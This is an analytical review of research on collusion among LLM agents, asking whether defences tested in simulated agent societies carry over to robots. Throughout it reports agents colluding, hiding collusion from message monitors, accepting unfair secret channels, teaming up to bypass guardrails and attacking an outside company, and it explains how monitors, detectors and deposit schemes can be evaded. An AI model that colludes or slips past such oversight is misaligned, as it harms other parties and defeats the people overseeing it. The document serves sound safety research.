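# Do collusion-resistance results from simulated agent societies transfer to real robots?

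## Collusion between agents and what transfer would mean

Programs increasingly use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to make decisions. In an LLM agent, the model chooses actions, uses tools and exchanges messages. When several agents share a task, some may collude, meaning they coordinate towards a goal that conflicts with the task. Researchers have proposed a range of defences against collusion and test them almost entirely in software. Engineers are also putting the same models in charge of robot arms and vehicles, so it matters whether a defence that works among simulated agents also works among physical robots.

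The software tests take place in simulated agent societies, where several agents interact over many steps without a physical machine. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical one, in which agents discuss a joint task, such as allocating software tickets or hospital transfers, over several rounds of messages and then act by setting variables through tool calls. An embodied agent, by contrast, senses and acts through a machine such as a robotic arm, a vehicle or a drone. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that such agents work with uncertain sensing and incomplete knowledge, and that their failures can injure people.

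In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) staged collusion between real machines to test a defence based on deposits and rewards. Two robot arms face two red blocks, and each arm aims to collect as many as it can. A robot car patrols the same workspace. A model that reads images and text controls each machine, and all three can exchange messages. The left arm offers the car a share of its takings if the car will park in front of the right arm. The car accepts, the right arm cannot reach the blocks, and the left arm picks up both.

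### What counts as collusion

Collusion is coordination by some of the agents toward a goal that conflicts with the task or rules set for all of them. The colluding agents form a coalition, here the left arm and the car. This definition does not specify how an observer would recognise collusion, and the formal definitions in the literature differ on that point.

*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues) defines collusion by who gains and who loses. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) restates the definition by comparing each agent's utility *U* under two joint policies, where a joint policy is a plan of behaviour for every agent. The policy π′ is weakly collusive relative to π if *U*(π′) > *U*(π) for every colluder and *U*(π′) < *U*(π) for every victim. If a block is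 worth 1 and the car's share is 0.4, the left arm goes from 1 to 1.6, the car from 0 to 0.4 and the right arm from 1 to 0, so the scene is weakly collusive. Strong collusion also requires both policies to be Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent could do better by changing only its own behaviour. In a single round, the scene doesn't meet this requirement unless something binds the left arm to give the car its share, because once the left arm has both blocks, it does better by keeping that share.

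Rose and colleagues object that nobody knows whether an LLM has coherent utilities to compare. They cite the 2026 incident in which agents under test at OpenAI coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. None of the agents ended up worse off, and the harm fell on an outsider. Their own definition requires at least two agents to communicate, whether directly, through intermediaries or by observing one another's past actions, and then to take actions that the operator classes as harmful. Ideally they would add a causal condition requiring that the agents would not have acted this way without the messages, but they drop it because an investigator cannot always rerun events with a message removed. Such reruns are often possible in software, but a physical scene never returns to exactly the same starting state, so the causal condition can almost never be tested among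 robots.

Nakamura and colleagues look at the joint task instead. They count a coalition as collusive if its choices lower the score on the intended objective by at least some amount Δ compared with normal operation. This is easy to compute, but it can miss the running example. If the objective is the number of blocks collected, the score is two with or without the deal. The measure detects collusion only if the designer has written a fair division, or the right arm's access, into the objective (Nakamura and colleagues allow other functions in its place). So any claim that a defence reduces collusion depends on a particular list of rules, and the robots' operator may have a different list from the simulation's designer.

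A photograph of the car standing in front of the right arm could have several explanations. In one, the two arms have agreed to take turns, and the car is keeping the right arm's side clear of traffic until the left arm has finished. This is also coordination, with messages and a robot in the way, but it serves the task. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, call the difficulty of telling such cases from collusion the boundary problem. Reading the messages may not be enough to tell them apart. In *Who Else Is In?* (2026), LLM agents found partners for collusion by hinting in ordinary public discussion, and monitors that could read the whole conversation missed many of these approaches.

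The car may instead have misjudged its own position and stopped a hand's width too far forward. That would be accidental interference, with no agreement involved. Liu and colleagues make the same point about the arms, where a slightly wrong grasp may come from a bad estimate of the block's position, a block that slipped, or a deliberate plan.

The car may also be broken or under an attacker's control. Engineers call a robot Byzantine if it sends false information or acts harmfully, whether through a fault or by design. A single Byzantine car can block the right arm in every round without being in a coalition, which needs at least two members. A defence that rewards agents for betraying their partners can't stop a car that has no partner. Liu and colleagues concede that their scheme may be less effective against irrational or Byzantine agents.

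### Where resistance comes from

Collusion resistance is the degree to which a system keeps collusion rare or harmless, given its agents, rules and monitoring. One measure of it is the collusion rate, the share of agents that take part in collusion under stated conditions. A rate measured with one model, one size of penalty and one kind of task may not hold for other combinations.

Some resistance comes from the model's own dispositions. The car turns down the left arm's offer because of its training or instructions. Nakamura and colleagues test for this by giving two agents a secret channel without instructing them to misuse it. Most of the models they tried showed some tendency to collude. Other resistance comes from outside the model. The car would take the deal, but rules, payments or monitoring make it unprofitable or impossible. Idowu and colleagues sort the human versions of these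 arrangements into sanctions, leniency and whistleblowing, monitoring and auditing, market design, and governance.

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated markets in which LLM agents play firms that choose how much to produce. Prohibiting collusion in the agents' instructions did not reliably reduce it. Publicly declared rules with automatic sanctions cut the incidence of severe collusion from 50% to 5.6%, with 90 runs in each condition. The models were the same throughout, so the reduction came from the enforcement.

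Liu and colleagues also address collusion from outside the model, using deposits. Each robot pays an honesty deposit when it joins and loses it if it is found to have colluded. A robot that accuses others pays a reporting deposit and loses it if the report fails. A verifier, which can be a person or a system, decides whether a report is true before any deposit is forfeited.

Transfer means that a result found in simulation also holds for physical robots. A disposition is carried over with the model's weights, but the model may behave differently when camera images replace text and its decisions move motors. Rules and payments are not in the weights, so somebody has to rebuild them around the machines, so that a blocked arm leads to a report, the report to a finding, and the finding to a penalty. An experimenter cannot tell from a low collusion rate in simulation alone which sort of resistance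 produced it, and has to remove the rules and measure again to find out.

### Existence, ranking and level

"The result transfers" can mean at least three things. An existence claim is that collusion can occur among agents of a certain kind. A ranking claim is that one defence works better than another, or than no defence. A level claim is that collusion stays below a stated rate. The table gives invented figures for the running example under three arrangements: no defence, the deposits, and a marked lane that the car's motor controller prevents it from leaving.

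| Rounds in 100 in which the left arm and the car collude | Simulation | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 60 | 45 |
| Deposits | 2 | 15 |
| Marked lane | 6 | 6 |

Suppose the operator has promised, based on the simulation, that deposits will keep collusion below 5 rounds in 100. The existence claim transfers, since physical arms and cars also make this deal. The level claim fails, with collusion at three times the promised limit, and the verifier's mistakes could be the cause. In simulation, the verifier has a perfect record of who blocked whom. In the real workspace, a blocking car looks like a badly parked one, so the verifier rejects many true reports and the deal becomes worth the risk. Deposits still work better than no defence, so that ranking transfers, but they no longer work better than the marked lane, which doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

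Existence claims can also fail. The real car may be so light that the right arm pushes it aside, in which case a coalition that worked in simulation would achieve nothing. *Software Engineering for Robotics* (2024), a workshop report, states that faults turn up in the field even after extensive simulation, and that faults found in simulation often do not occur in the field.

A robot simulator can overstate how often control policies succeed and still rank them correctly. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every policy succeeded more often in simulation than on the real arm, by 9 to 31 percentage points, but comparisons between policies carried over. These figures measure skill at moving objects, not collusion.

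The claims also need different evidence on hardware. One well-documented physical run is enough to establish an existence claim. To support a level claim such as "below 5 in 100" at 95% confidence, an operator needs 59 independent rounds without a single case, since 0.95 to the power 59 is just under 0.05. Those rounds must also resemble the conditions of use. A promise that a group of robots is safe enough to deploy is usually a level claim, which is the hardest of the three to carry over from simulation.

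### What a simulator leaves out

The term "reality gap" can mean the difference between how a robot system performs in simulation and on hardware. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) instead use it for the mismatch between the two environments, and call the difference in results the performance gap. They write the performance gap as |*J*<sub>sim</sub>(π) − *J*<sub>real</sub>(π)|, where *J* is the average score that a policy π earns. A large mismatch between environments need not produce a large performance gap if the policy tolerates the mismatch.

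Their survey lists what simulators simplify or omit. Most treat a robot's links as perfectly rigid and reduce contact to a few points with a simple law of friction, although real surfaces deform, stick and slip. They rarely model wear or the battery, whose voltage sags under load and weakens the motors. People appear as simple figures with predefined movements, which matters if the verifier is a human supervisor. In the running example, each neglected physical effect adds an innocent explanation for a failure. The gripper might drop a block because the surface is smooth, or the car might stop in the wrong place because its wheels slipped.

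Most collusion experiments are further from hardware than the simulators in that survey, which at least approximate physics. In a society of agents that exchange text and set variables, "the car blocks the right arm" is a log entry that becomes true when the program writes it, and the experimenter can pass it to a verifier immediately and without error. A result from such an environment would have to transfer first to a world with physics, and then from simulated physics to real machines. Studies of the reality gap in robotics measure only the second transfer.

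### The argument from simulation to robots

Anyone who relies on a simulated result to trust a defence on robots is making an argument of roughly this form:

1. The defence reduces collusion in simulation.
2. On robots, reports and penalties come in time.
3. The verifier can tell collusion from accident.
4. The physical task gives the agents the same incentives.
5. The agents choose alike in both settings.

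Therefore the defence reduces collusion among robots.

The car's decision shows how the premises fit together. Let *s* be the share the left arm offers, *D* the car's honesty deposit and *p* the chance that the car loses the deposit if it takes the deal. Leaving aside the rewards for informers, a car that considers only its expected gains refuses when *pD* > *s*. With a share of 40 and a deposit of 200, it refuses as long as *p* is above 0.2. In a simulation with a perfect record, *p* can be close to 1. On hardware, *p* falls if the report arrives after the blocks have gone (premise 2) or if the verifier mistakes the blocking for a parking error (premise 3). The value of *s*, and the time and battery the car uses to stand in the way, depend on the physical task (premise 4). The inequality predicts the car's choice only if the model in the car responds to such stakes as it did in the simulation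 (premise 5).

The conclusion is only that the defence reduces collusion, which is a ranking claim comparing it with no defence. A level claim would need to replace the yes-or-no premises with numbers for how late the reports are, how often the verifier errs and how far the incentives shift. If a premise is false, the simulation is no longer a reason for confidence that the defence works on robots, but it might still work for some other reason, for instance because a slow car gives the right arm longer to send a complaint.

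How much each premise matters depends on the defence. A deposit scheme depends on all five. The marked lane needs neither reports nor a verifier, so premises 2 and 3 don't apply, and it depends mostly on whether the controller keeps the car inside the lines. Premises 2 and 3 also don't apply to a model trained to refuse such offers, which depends almost entirely on premise 5. Premise 1 is the only one that software experiments can settle on their own.

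## What simulated agent societies show about collusion and its prevention

Premise 1 is that a defence reduces collusion in simulation. To test it, researchers need a simulation in which agents collude, and many create one by telling some of the agents to collude. Such an experiment can show how much harm a coalition does and how to limit it, but not how often agents would form one on their own.

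### A task with a known best answer

In *Colosseum*, Nakamura and colleagues give their agents a distributed constraint optimisation problem. Each variable belongs to one agent and has a finite list of possible values. The agents should choose values that maximise a joint score, which is the sum of small functions that each depend on a few variables. In the software-ticket task, each agent's only variable is which ticket it takes, if any. The score rises with each ticket taken, and rises more for urgent ones. It falls with the effort involved, which is greater for an agent that lacks the right skills, and it also falls when two agents claim the same ticket.

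The experimenter can calculate the best possible joint score and measure any shortfall against it. Because the agents choose only once, the experimenter can also calculate what would have happened if some of them had chosen differently, without rerunning the conversation. But the format leaves out memory and delayed consequences, which matter a good deal when robots share a workspace all day.

Nakamura and colleagues use regret to measure collusion in agents' actions. An agent's regret is the best reward it could have earned by changing only its own choice, minus the reward it earned. Coalition advantage is the mean regret of agents outside the coalition minus the mean regret of those inside it. Overall regret is the gap between the group's score and the best possible score, rescaled from 0 to 1.

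Suppose A and B form a coalition, and C and D are outsiders. A and B each earn 9 points but could have earned at most 10, so each has a regret of 1. C earns 4 and D earns 6, but either could have earned 9 from a ticket that nobody took, so their regrets are 5 and 3. Mean regret is 1 inside the coalition and 4 outside it, so the coalition advantage is 3. If the best joint plan scores 34 and the worst scores 4, the four agents' total of 28 gives an overall regret of (34 − 28)/(34 − 4) = 0.2.

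Coalition advantage can also rise without harming the other agents. If A and B use a private channel only to decide who takes which ticket, and each now earns 10, the advantage rises to 4 while C and D are no worse off. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of a private channel's secrecy from that of the extra communication it allows.

Another model judges the messages. It reads the conversation and answers three differently worded questions, each with a score from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 5, and the final score is the average. Three people also rated 36 of the transcripts. The judge's ranking matched theirs fairly well on the simplest question (rank correlation 0.67) and less well on the other two (0.37 and 0.42).

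### Collusion without instructions

In the secret-channel probe, the experimenters gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel and described it as neutrally as the public one. They ran this with nineteen models, and in a second condition also told the pair to maximise their combined reward. The table compares both conditions with runs that had no private channel.

| Models out of 19 | Coalition advantage rose | Judge's score rose by at least 1 |
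|---|---|---|
| Private channel only | 11 (57.89%) | 2 (10.53%) |
| Private channel and instruction | 15 (78.95%) | 15 (78.95%) |

The top row is the main evidence for the claim that most models collude without instructions, and it is weak. If the channel made no difference and each model were equally likely to fall above or below zero, 11 or more of the 19 would fall above zero about one time in three. The result with instructions is much stronger, because 15 or more would fall above zero about one time in a hundred under the same assumptions.

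An appendix on statistical significance supports this conclusion. Averaged over the nineteen models, the private channel raised the judge's score by 0.51, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.71. It raised coalition advantage by 0.31, but that interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19, which includes zero. The channel therefore changed what the agents wrote but had no detectable effect on what they did. The half-point rise in the judge's score is also small on a scale where 1 means very weak hints and 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation.

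Nakamura and colleagues then tested one model, GPT-4.1-mini, on 50 random seeds instead of 10. Its coalition advantage rose by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They had picked this model because its effect looked large in the first test, and they call the result exploratory.

The agents in this probe had no say in whether they got the channel. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) let agents choose, using two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down, claiming they match a target card, and the next player may challenge the claim. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a nearby river. Zeng and Rudzicz offered one player a secret channel or a set of secret strategic hints, and said openly that the tool was unfair to the others. The player could refuse without penalty, and so could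 the partner it picked.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused them every time, but both started accepting them when a neutral description left out the unfairness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted the neutral offer. When the offer raised ethical concerns, acceptance among the larger models fell to 16% or less.

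The usual instruction to maximise points explains part of this. Without it, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints 14% of the time instead of always, though it still always accepted the channel. Its choice of partner also mattered. GPT-4.1 proposed 97% of its hint alliances to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which declined, and only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to a working alliance. A single model that refuses can therefore protect a mixed group, but a fleet of robots that all run one model wouldn't have this protection if that model accepts.

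Other researchers look for collusion in longer or more varied simulations. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* reports that collusion-like coordination appears regularly across repeated trials, in settings that include competition for shared resources. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) at Emergence AI present a platform on which agents run continuously for weeks. They argue that gradual changes in behaviour and influence between different models emerge only over such periods.

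Emergence first ran five 15-day simulations, four with a single model each and one with a mix of models. According to Fortune (2026), the Claude society stayed largely stable and democratic, with no crime, while the Grok society recorded 183 crimes and died out within four days. With one run per model, nobody can tell how much of this difference was due to chance. The crime count also doesn't measure collusion, because it includes crimes such as theft and arson that an agent can commit alone.

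Emergence also has a commercial interest in the subject because, according to Tech Monitor, it builds autonomous agents and orchestration systems for enterprise use. Verdict reports that the company concludes that safeguards inside the model are not enough and that agents, including those used in robotics, drones and vehicles, need guardrails grounded in formal verification. The company is inferring from simulation to robots, and the five runs compared models rather than guardrails.

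A second Emergence study deals with collusion more directly. Angelo (2026), in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*, reports on eight simulations of how leading models handle cybersecurity threats, and says that agents can easily team up to get around restrictions. The claim is that collusion can happen, and whether it covers unprompted collusion depends on the agents' exact instructions, because an agent ordered to test a barrier is much weaker evidence than one that does so unasked.

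### Collusion on paper and hidden collusion

Agents' messages and actions can disagree. Agents may plan in text to collude but then choose actions that don't carry out the plan, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". In hidden collusion, the agents' actions favour the coalition although the judge finds little sign of collusion in their messages.

In one example of collusion on paper, two Kimi-K2-Instruct agents in a group of six tried to collude over tickets and gained little. The experimenters then let the pair choose first, to test whether turn order was the cause, and again saw no significant gain. Better tickets were available, but the pair didn't take them. Nakamura and colleagues attribute this to poor coordination. If they are right, a more capable model might carry out the same plan. The evidence on capability is mixed, however, because among agents not instructed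 to collude, the larger models showed less collusion in their actions than the smaller ones.

*Colosseum* is inconsistent about unprompted collusion. The main text calls it mostly hidden, because coalition advantage rose in 11 models while the judge's score rose by at least one point in only 2. The appendix on significance calls it mainly attempted, meaning collusion on paper. The appendix's reading is better supported, because the main text counts any rise in advantage, however small, but ignores rises of less than one point in the judge's score, which rose by about half a point on average.

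The models whose messages looked most collusive also did not gain the most from their actions. Across the nineteen models, the correlation between the two measures was −0.24 without instructions and −0.14 with them, neither of which differs significantly from zero. An operator who monitors robots' messages may therefore suspect different machines from one who monitors their movements. In the example of the two arms and the car, the operator reading messages might report a deal that the car never carried out, while the one watching movements might report a blocked arm without finding any deal behind it.

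### What a coalition can achieve

A coalition's power depends heavily on who belongs to it. In the hospital task, departments schedule patients and one agent, the provisioner, moves supplies between sites. Nakamura and colleagues told coalitions to help themselves discreetly, to help themselves without regard for the group, or to damage the group's result even if their own results suffered.

Coalitions that included the provisioner achieved these goals more reliably. When they pursued their own reward, their regret stayed between 0.02 and 0.08, while the group's overall regret, at 0.04 to 0.09, matched that of honest agents. A monitor that tracked only the joint score would not have detected the collusion. When these coalitions attempted sabotage, overall regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.3. Departments colluding without the provisioner had regrets of 0.2 to 0.32 when they discreetly pursued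 their own reward. When those running on Kimi-K2-Instruct attempted sabotage, overall regret reached only 0.07. The robot car has leverage similar to the provisioner's because it controls access to the blocks.

Zeng and Rudzicz measured how their secret tools changed play, using four small open-weight models and three random seeds. Pairs of Liar's Bar players with the channel challenged 30.7% of the time, down from 97.6%, and their average score per game rose from 10.33 to 31.80. Promises not to challenge each other appeared in 73.7% of their messages. In Cleanup, the players outside the alliance almost stopped cleaning the river, and an index of reward equality (1 means equal shares) ended at 0.670, compared with 0.937 in games without a tool. The agents with the channel worked out these arrangements themselves, whereas the hints told partners not to challenge each other, so pairs that accepted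 the hints were then following instructions.

Group size also matters. Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, simulated a social network and an online marketplace with 1,000 agents and instructed 100 of them to spread misinformation or promote dishonest sellers. Coalitions without a leader did more harm than those in which a leader assigned tasks. When the experimenters varied the number of malicious agents but kept their total activity the same, a single malicious agent reduced the spread of misinformation, and the spread increased significantly only with more than ten. The implications for a workspace with three robots are unclear.

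*GroupGuard* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied groups closer to that size. Five agents answered questions on mathematics, general knowledge and programming, and the experimenters assigned two of them to mislead the rest. The comparison isolates the effect of coordination well because only the attackers' cooperation changed, not their number. With the model DeepSeek-V3.1, the most effective uncoordinated attack led the group to a wrong answer on 31.6% of questions, compared with 46.4% for the most effective coordinated attack.

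### Defences and the information they need

Nakamura and colleagues tested two defences, both against agents instructed to collude or mislead. In the first, a monitoring model reads the private channel of the ticket task and posts any coalition planning it finds on the public board. Across 40 paired runs, coalition advantage fell from 3.799 to 0.417. The 95% interval for the reduction runs from 0.709 to 6.055, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. The monitor flags any private agreement about who takes which ticket, whether or not it harms anyone. Nakamura and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate.

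The second defence addresses false claims. In a meeting-scheduling task, adversaries tell the others that a colleague is away all week. When the experimenters gave every agent an unalterable record of that colleague's real availability, acceptance of the false claim fell from 8 cases in 40 to none. The adversaries sent about as many misleading messages as before, so the fall was due to the record. If the 40 cases are independent, the true acceptance rate with the record could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence.

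Ren and colleagues compared three defences. The most effective was to attach a warning, halfway through a run, to every post or product from a malicious agent. Misinformation then spread more slowly, and the dishonest sellers' profits stopped growing. Periodic bans, based on GPT-4's judgement of each agent's recent behaviour, worked less well, and teaching honest users beforehand to recognise misleading content worked least well. The warnings depended on flawless labelling, which Ren and colleagues point out is an ideal case. If a platform missed half of the malicious posts, bans might work better than warnings, even in simulation.

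The detector used to decide the bans was right 94.7% of the time at the second check and 91.3% at the tenth. These figures overstate how well it worked, because only 100 of the 1,000 agents were malicious at the start, and a detector that called every agent honest would have been right 90% of the time. In that starting population, 91.3% accuracy means 87 errors. The detector might have caught all 100 malicious agents and wrongly accused 87 honest ones, or accused no honest agents and caught only 13 malicious ones. Ren and colleagues report that it caught a smaller share of the malicious agents as the survivors adapted to the bans.

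Tao and colleagues' GroupGuard defence also identifies and isolates colluders. An auditing model labels each message as support, questioning or information, and builds a graph of who supports or questions whom. The system sends agents that form a suspicious pattern a test question designed to separate attackers from honest agents, then blocks outgoing messages from any it identifies as attackers. For one type of attack, the test questions raised detection accuracy from 63.4% to 83.2%.

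Across three models and three types of attack, GroupGuard's average accuracy ranged from 71.2% to 88.0%. It beat AutoDefense by 4 to 22 percentage points, a clear margin in most cases. It also beat G-Safeguard, the stronger of the two methods, in eight of nine comparisons, but never by more than 2.4 points. With 100 questions per dataset, that ranking is too close to rely on, even in simulation.

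Tao and colleagues' attackers can act only through language, so they lose all influence once they can no longer send messages. A robot car without a working radio can still interfere physically, for example by parking in front of the right arm.

### Which claims could transfer

The table sorts these experiments by the source of the collusion and by which of the three kinds of claim about robots they could support if the other premises hold.

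| Experiment | Source of the collusion | What counted as resistance | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues, secret channel | Unprompted, mainly in messages | No rise in coalition advantage or judge's score | Existence |
| Nakamura and colleagues, two defences | Instructed | Lower coalition advantage, fewer false beliefs | Ranking |
| Zeng and Rudzicz | Chosen by the agents after an offer | Refusing the tool | Existence |
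| Ren and colleagues | Instructed | Less reach, lower profits | Ranking |
| Tao and colleagues | Instructed | Identifying attackers, restoring correct answers | Ranking |
| Emergence AI, five runs | Crime counted, not collusion | Little crime | None on collusion |
| Emergence AI, eight runs, as told by Angelo | Agents teaming up | Staying within restrictions | Existence |

None of these studies supports a claim about how common collusion would be among real robots. In some, the experimenters chose the number of colluders, such as 2 in 5 or 100 in 1,000, so the results show how much damage colluders do but not how common they are. Zeng and Rudzicz measured how often agents choose to collude, but the rate went from 0% to 100% when the wording of an offer changed, so it can't be used to guarantee how robots will behave. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues come closer because they counted how often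 severe collusion occurred in their market simulations, though only for one set of penalties.

The studies tested all the outside defences in the table on agents instructed to collude. This may make the tests harder than real use, because such agents keep trying. It may also make them easier, because agents told to form a coalition tend to discuss it openly, which gives a monitor something to find. If the car gradually came to favour the left arm over many rounds, with almost no messages about it, the audit that worked so well on the ticket task would have little to flag. None of the studies tested that audit on agents that had begun to collude without being told to.

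## The deposit-and-reporting scheme tested in simulation and on three robots

Liu and colleagues designed their deposit scheme for robots and tested it both in simulation and on real robots. Unlike a ban, a deposit works only if the agent would rather keep its money than break the rules. A test of deposits therefore has to let the models choose whether to collude, and only some of the simulated experiments do.

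The scheme assumes an honest system manager, who sets the rules and acts as the verifier. It also assumes that each robot is an independent party that maximises its own payoff and follows the rules when it has nothing to gain by breaking them. Independence matters because forfeiting a deposit has to be a loss to someone. If one company owned both arms and the car in the running example, a forfeited deposit would only move between its own accounts. The penalty would then be only a number in the models' prompts, although a model might still respond to it.

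### From registration to payment

On joining, each robot pays its honesty deposit into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases money when preset conditions hold. A robot that works honestly gets the deposit back when it leaves. The rules do not forbid collusion. They offer a reward for reporting it, so an agent that has already agreed to a deal can still profit by giving the deal away. A report then goes through five steps:

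1. The reporter sends the manager an encrypted message with the number of colluders and creates a single-use payment address. It signs with a ring signature, which proves that the signer belongs to a group without revealing which member signed.
2. The manager checks the signature, sets up a second contract and pays the reward into it. The reporter adds its reporting deposit, which is as large as the honesty deposit.
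3. The reporter sends its evidence, which consists of the planned event, the names of the colluders and a timestamp.
4. The manager watches the accused agents to see whether they do what the report predicted.
5. If they do, they lose their honesty deposits and the contract pays the reporter. If they don't, the reporter loses its reporting deposit.

Only the first valid report earns a reward. The reporter forfeits its honesty deposit along with the other colluders, so to outsiders it looks like another punished colluder. The reward contains one deposit for every colluder, including the reporter, so the reporter recovers its own deposit and keeps the rest. The manager recovers the cost of the reward from the forfeited deposits.

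Suppose each deposit is 200 and the left arm offers the car 40 to block the right arm. If the car reports the deal and the manager confirms it, the car gains the left arm's 200, five times what it was offered. But the manager confirms a report by watching the collusion happen, so after reporting, the car must still drive in front of the right arm or lose its reporting deposit. The car must also report before the collusion starts causing damage, because a later report earns nothing. The manager can confirm the deal after that deadline, so the left arm may have taken both blocks before the confirmation.

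The left arm could also call off the deal after the car has reported it, which would make the report fail. Liu and colleagues reply that colluders demand collateral from one another, and that the reporter would receive the collateral of any colluder that withdraws. This protects the car only if the colluders have already collected collateral.

The fourth step is a form of detection, although Liu and colleagues describe the scheme as free of detection. The report does make detection easier, because a supervisor who knows in advance that the car will park in front of the right arm has less to work out than one who finds it there without warning. The supervisor still has to tell the predicted manoeuvre from a parking error.

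Collateral can also undermine the scheme directly, because a coalition can punish a member who reports it by keeping that member's collateral. With *n* colluders and a deposit of *D*, the reporter earns (*n* − 1)*D*, and Liu and colleagues calculate that collateral above this amount would remove the incentive to report. Nothing stops a coalition from demanding that much, so the scheme depends on the other colluders not finding out who reported.

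Liu and colleagues give an adversary about a 1 in 10 chance of identifying the reporter in a group of ten. That is right for an adversary who sees only the signature, but colluders know more. If only the members of a coalition of *n* knew of the plan, a member that did not report has *n* − 1 suspects. In a coalition of two it has one, so the left arm would know at once that the car had reported it.

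Making and checking a ring signature took only 0.04 milliseconds on average, and deploying a contract in a development tool cost about $0.30.

### Payoffs and the deposit bound

Let *N* agents share *M* tasks. Each task pays *r* and costs *c* to carry out, so the profit per task is *u* = *r* − *c*, and an honest agent expects to earn *Mu*/*N*. An agent that colludes can gain in two ways. It may get *S* extra tasks, and it may skip the work on *k* tasks while still collecting the pay. Its total payoff is then

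(*M*/*N* + *S*)*u* + *kc*.

A reporter receives the deposits of the other colluders, (*n* − 1)*D*. Reporting pays at least as much as colluding when

*D* ≥ [(*M*/*N* + *S*)*u* + *kc*] / (*n* − 1).

To be safe, Liu and colleagues assume that the colluders take all the tasks, which gives each of them *M*/*n*. Without skipped work, the condition becomes *D* ≥ *Mu* / [*n*(*n* − 1)]. The smallest coalition needs the largest deposit, because two colluders share all the gains while a reporter can collect only one deposit. With *n* = 2, the bound is *Mu*/2, half the total profit from all tasks in the system. Liu and colleagues state this figure, which leaves out the term *kc*, so the deposit must be higher if a robot can collect pay for costly work it has skipped.

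They conclude that, with a deposit this large, reporting strictly dominates colluding, meaning that it pays more whatever the other agents do, but the proof does not establish this. It assumes that every reporter gets the full reward, although only the first valid report earns one. Also, if every member reports and abandons the plan, the manager has nothing to confirm. The proof does support the weaker conclusion that a coalition is unstable when its members expect nobody to report, because any member can then gain by reporting first.

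The same payoffs determine whether a false accusation is profitable. If the manager wrongly accepts it with probability *p*, the accuser expects *p*(*n* − 1)*D* − (1 − *p*)*D*. Because *D* multiplies both terms, the accusation loses money on average only if *p* is below 1/*n*, whatever the size of the deposit. For example, an agent that falsely describes a coalition of five profits on average if the manager accepts more than one such report in five. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' argument that a sufficiently large deposit makes the expected payoff negative.

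### What the completion rates measure

The simulation has ten agents, 1,000 time steps and 1,000 tasks of five different lengths. Each task pays 100, and both kinds of deposit are 1,000. Agents take tasks from a shared pool by a fixed rule, preferring tasks with no queue and then those with short queues. In each run, two to five randomly selected agents collude. In a resource monopoly, they give way to one another and restrict the other agents' access to tasks. In spatial blocking, one colluder occupies key positions to obstruct the other agents.

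Liu and colleagues repeated each condition 1,000 times. Without collusion, the group completed 70.5% of the tasks. The table gives the completion rates with collusion.

| Colluders | Monopoly, no report | Blocking, no report | Either type, one valid report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71.7% | 62.3% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 72.3% | 66.5% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 72.9% | 70.1% | 70.5% |
| 5 | 73.5% | 72.3% | 70.5–70.6% |

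Monopolies raised the completion rate, so an operator who watched only that rate would have seen an improvement. The operator would have noticed blocking only when the coalition was small. Two blockers cut the rate by about eight percentage points, but the loss shrank as the coalition grew. Four blockers barely lowered the rate, and with five it was higher than with none. Liu and colleagues explain that a larger coalition completes enough tasks to hide the disruption.

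The reported processing times allow a better check. Multiplying the number of completed tasks by the average time per task gives the time the group spent on finished work, out of the 10,000 steps available to the ten agents. This was about 9,860 steps at baseline and 9,856 with two monopolists, so the group with monopolists was just as busy but completed slightly shorter tasks. With two blockers it was about 7,420, so roughly a quarter of the group's time produced no finished task. With five blockers it was still only about 8,390, although throughput looked healthy. An operator who tracked this time could have noticed blocking at every coalition size but would have missed the monopoly.

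The return to 70.5% in the last column of the table shows only that the simulated system works normally again after somebody has reported a coalition and the manager has stopped it. The condition fixes who colludes and who reports, so a valid report arrives every time. The manager also never made a mistake. In the runs with one true and two false reports, it confirmed an average of exactly one report over 1,000 repetitions, for both types of collusion and all four coalition sizes. No task failed in any condition, so the manager never had to tell sabotage from an accident.

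The earnings also follow largely from the settings. Honest agents earned about 7,000, which is 70 tasks at 100 each. False accusers earned about 6,000, which is the same income minus a deposit of 1,000. These figures therefore cannot confirm that false accusations are unprofitable on average when the verifier makes mistakes.

### Collusion rates from the models' own choices

In a second group of experiments, Liu and colleagues had Gemini-3.1-pro-preview, ChatGPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 decide whether to collude. They raised the honesty deposit from zero to 4,000 and varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

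At temperature 0 and without a deposit, the collusion rate was 100%. Gemini stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000 and DeepSeek at 2,000. At temperature 0.5, DeepSeek's collusion rate fell below 5% only at a deposit of 2,500. At temperature 1, the rates for all three models came close to zero only at deposits between 3,000 and 4,000.

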